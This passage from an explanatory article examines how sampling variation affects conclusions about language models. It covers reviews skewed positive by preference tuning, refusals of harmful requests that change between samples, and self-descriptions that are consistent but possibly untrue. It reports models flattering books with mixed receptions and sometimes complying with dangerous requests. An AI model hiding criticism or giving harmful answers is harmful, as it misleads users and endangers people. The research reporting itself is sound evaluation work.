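with all three ratings between 0 and 1. A worthless story therefore contributes nothing. Preference-tuned models again had the higher scores, which makes it less likely that the result for programs comes only from the formula. But here the conclusion depends on one model's opinion of what makes a good story.

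### Narrower than the training data

Another way to decide whether a model's range of answers is too narrow is to compare it with the human writing the model learned from. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) define *generative monoculture* as model output that is less varied than the training data in some chosen attribute. Developers rarely publish that data, so the researchers used public collections that were probably part of it.

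For opinions, they took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books and asked five models for up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier labelled each review positive or negative. The share of positive human reviews ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the book. For Llama 2's chat model, the share was above 85% for most books. If nine of ten reviews are positive, pair agreement on sentiment is 80%.

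Because of this agreement, someone who asked the model about a book with a mixed reception would probably not learn that many readers disliked it. Raising the temperature, changing top-p and asking the model to write as a particular person did not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues suspect that training for human preferences caused it, since a preference for a pleasant tone could carry over into tasks that call for criticism.

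GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote solutions to 100 easy competitive programming problems, with at least 20 per problem. The models used a narrower range of algorithms than human programmers did, but their code was more often correct and efficient, so in those respects the narrowing was an improvement.

Even good code can be too uniform. If programmers at many companies receive nearly the same solution and it contains a security flaw, an attacker who finds the flaw once can exploit it in many places. Low variation can therefore benefit each user but harm users collectively, and we can't tell from a pair agreement figure which effect matters more.

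### Refusals that change between samples

Repeated sampling also matters for safety tests, which often send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each request went to each model 20 times, five at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The last three columns show how many requests received more than one label:

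| Model | Responses that refused | Label changed, temperature 0 | Label changed, temperature 1 | Label changed, all 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is not directly comparable with the two before it because it mixes temperatures and, like the total agreement rate, depends on the number of responses.

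A model can be stable and still be unsafe. Gemma 3 was the most stable of the four models but refused least often, and a model that complied with every harmful request would be perfectly stable. Assessing a model's safety therefore requires both the refusal rate and the variation around it.

Some label changes come from the judge rather than the model being tested. Larsen found that the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero. A second judge's labels matched those of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89% of responses, and using the second judge's labels raised the share of unstable requests for Llama 3.1 from 27.3% to 32%. A study that reports how often behaviour changes should therefore also measure how often the judge labels the same text differently.

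The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama 3.1, the most common label covered an average of 57% of responses to copyright requests, compared with 99% for self-harm. The self-harm figure is less certain because it comes from only 15 requests, while the copyright figure comes from 112. Copyright is a less clear-cut kind of harm, since quoting a little of a text may be fine when reproducing all of it is not. Variation on these requests may indicate that they are at the edge of what the model's training clearly covered.

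Larsen concludes that testing each request once is not reliable enough. For Llama 3.1, a single response matched the most common label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. One response is therefore a poor basis for a claim about a particular request, but using one response per request is much less of a problem for an average, because chance refusals and chance compliances partly cancel out. With one response to each of the 876 requests, a refusal rate of about 79% has a standard error of at most about 1.4 percentage points.

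The most common label can also miss rare harmful answers. If a model complies with a dangerous request 5% of the time, its most common label is "refusal", but someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Detecting that risk takes many samples per request, even if the average refusal rate is already precise. These four models are small and none is current, so their rates are no guide to today's leading models, but the same calculation applies to any model whose answers vary.

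### What a single answer can support

One sampled answer proves that the model can produce that answer under those settings, which is enough for some purposes. For example, a single response with working instructions for a weapon shows that the model's safeguards can fail.

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model usually does. If a researcher predicts an answer and the model gives it on the first try, the answer's true probability could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. The prediction has to come before the answer, because any long response is extremely improbable word for word, and calculating the probability of one chosen afterward proves nothing. People who share a striking screenshot of a chatbot may also have tried many times before getting it, which makes the answer look more typical than it is.

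Repeating a prompt lets us estimate how likely a model is to give a particular answer, which a single response can't do. If GPT-4o recommends the same car in 50 out of 50 responses, the probability of that recommendation, for that prompt and those settings, is at least 94% at 95% confidence. The model then has a stable *disposition*, or tendency, to give that answer when asked in that way. A slightly different prompt might still lead it to recommend another car, and repeating the original prompt can't rule that out.

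The fact that a model consistently gives an answer is not evidence that the answer is true. More samples give a more precise estimate of what the model says, but they all come from the same model and share any mistake it learned. Evidence for the answer has to come from somewhere else, such as reliability records or road tests if the question is about a car.

A model's descriptions of itself can also be consistent without being true. Suppose every response includes the claim that the model enjoys solving puzzles. The claim might appear because developers trained the model on a fixed description of its character, or because people in its training data often say such things. Either would produce perfect agreement whether or not the claim was true. Offering the model a choice between puzzles and other tasks would at least test whether its behaviour matches its description. If it nearly always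 chose something else, the description would be a poor guide to what it does.
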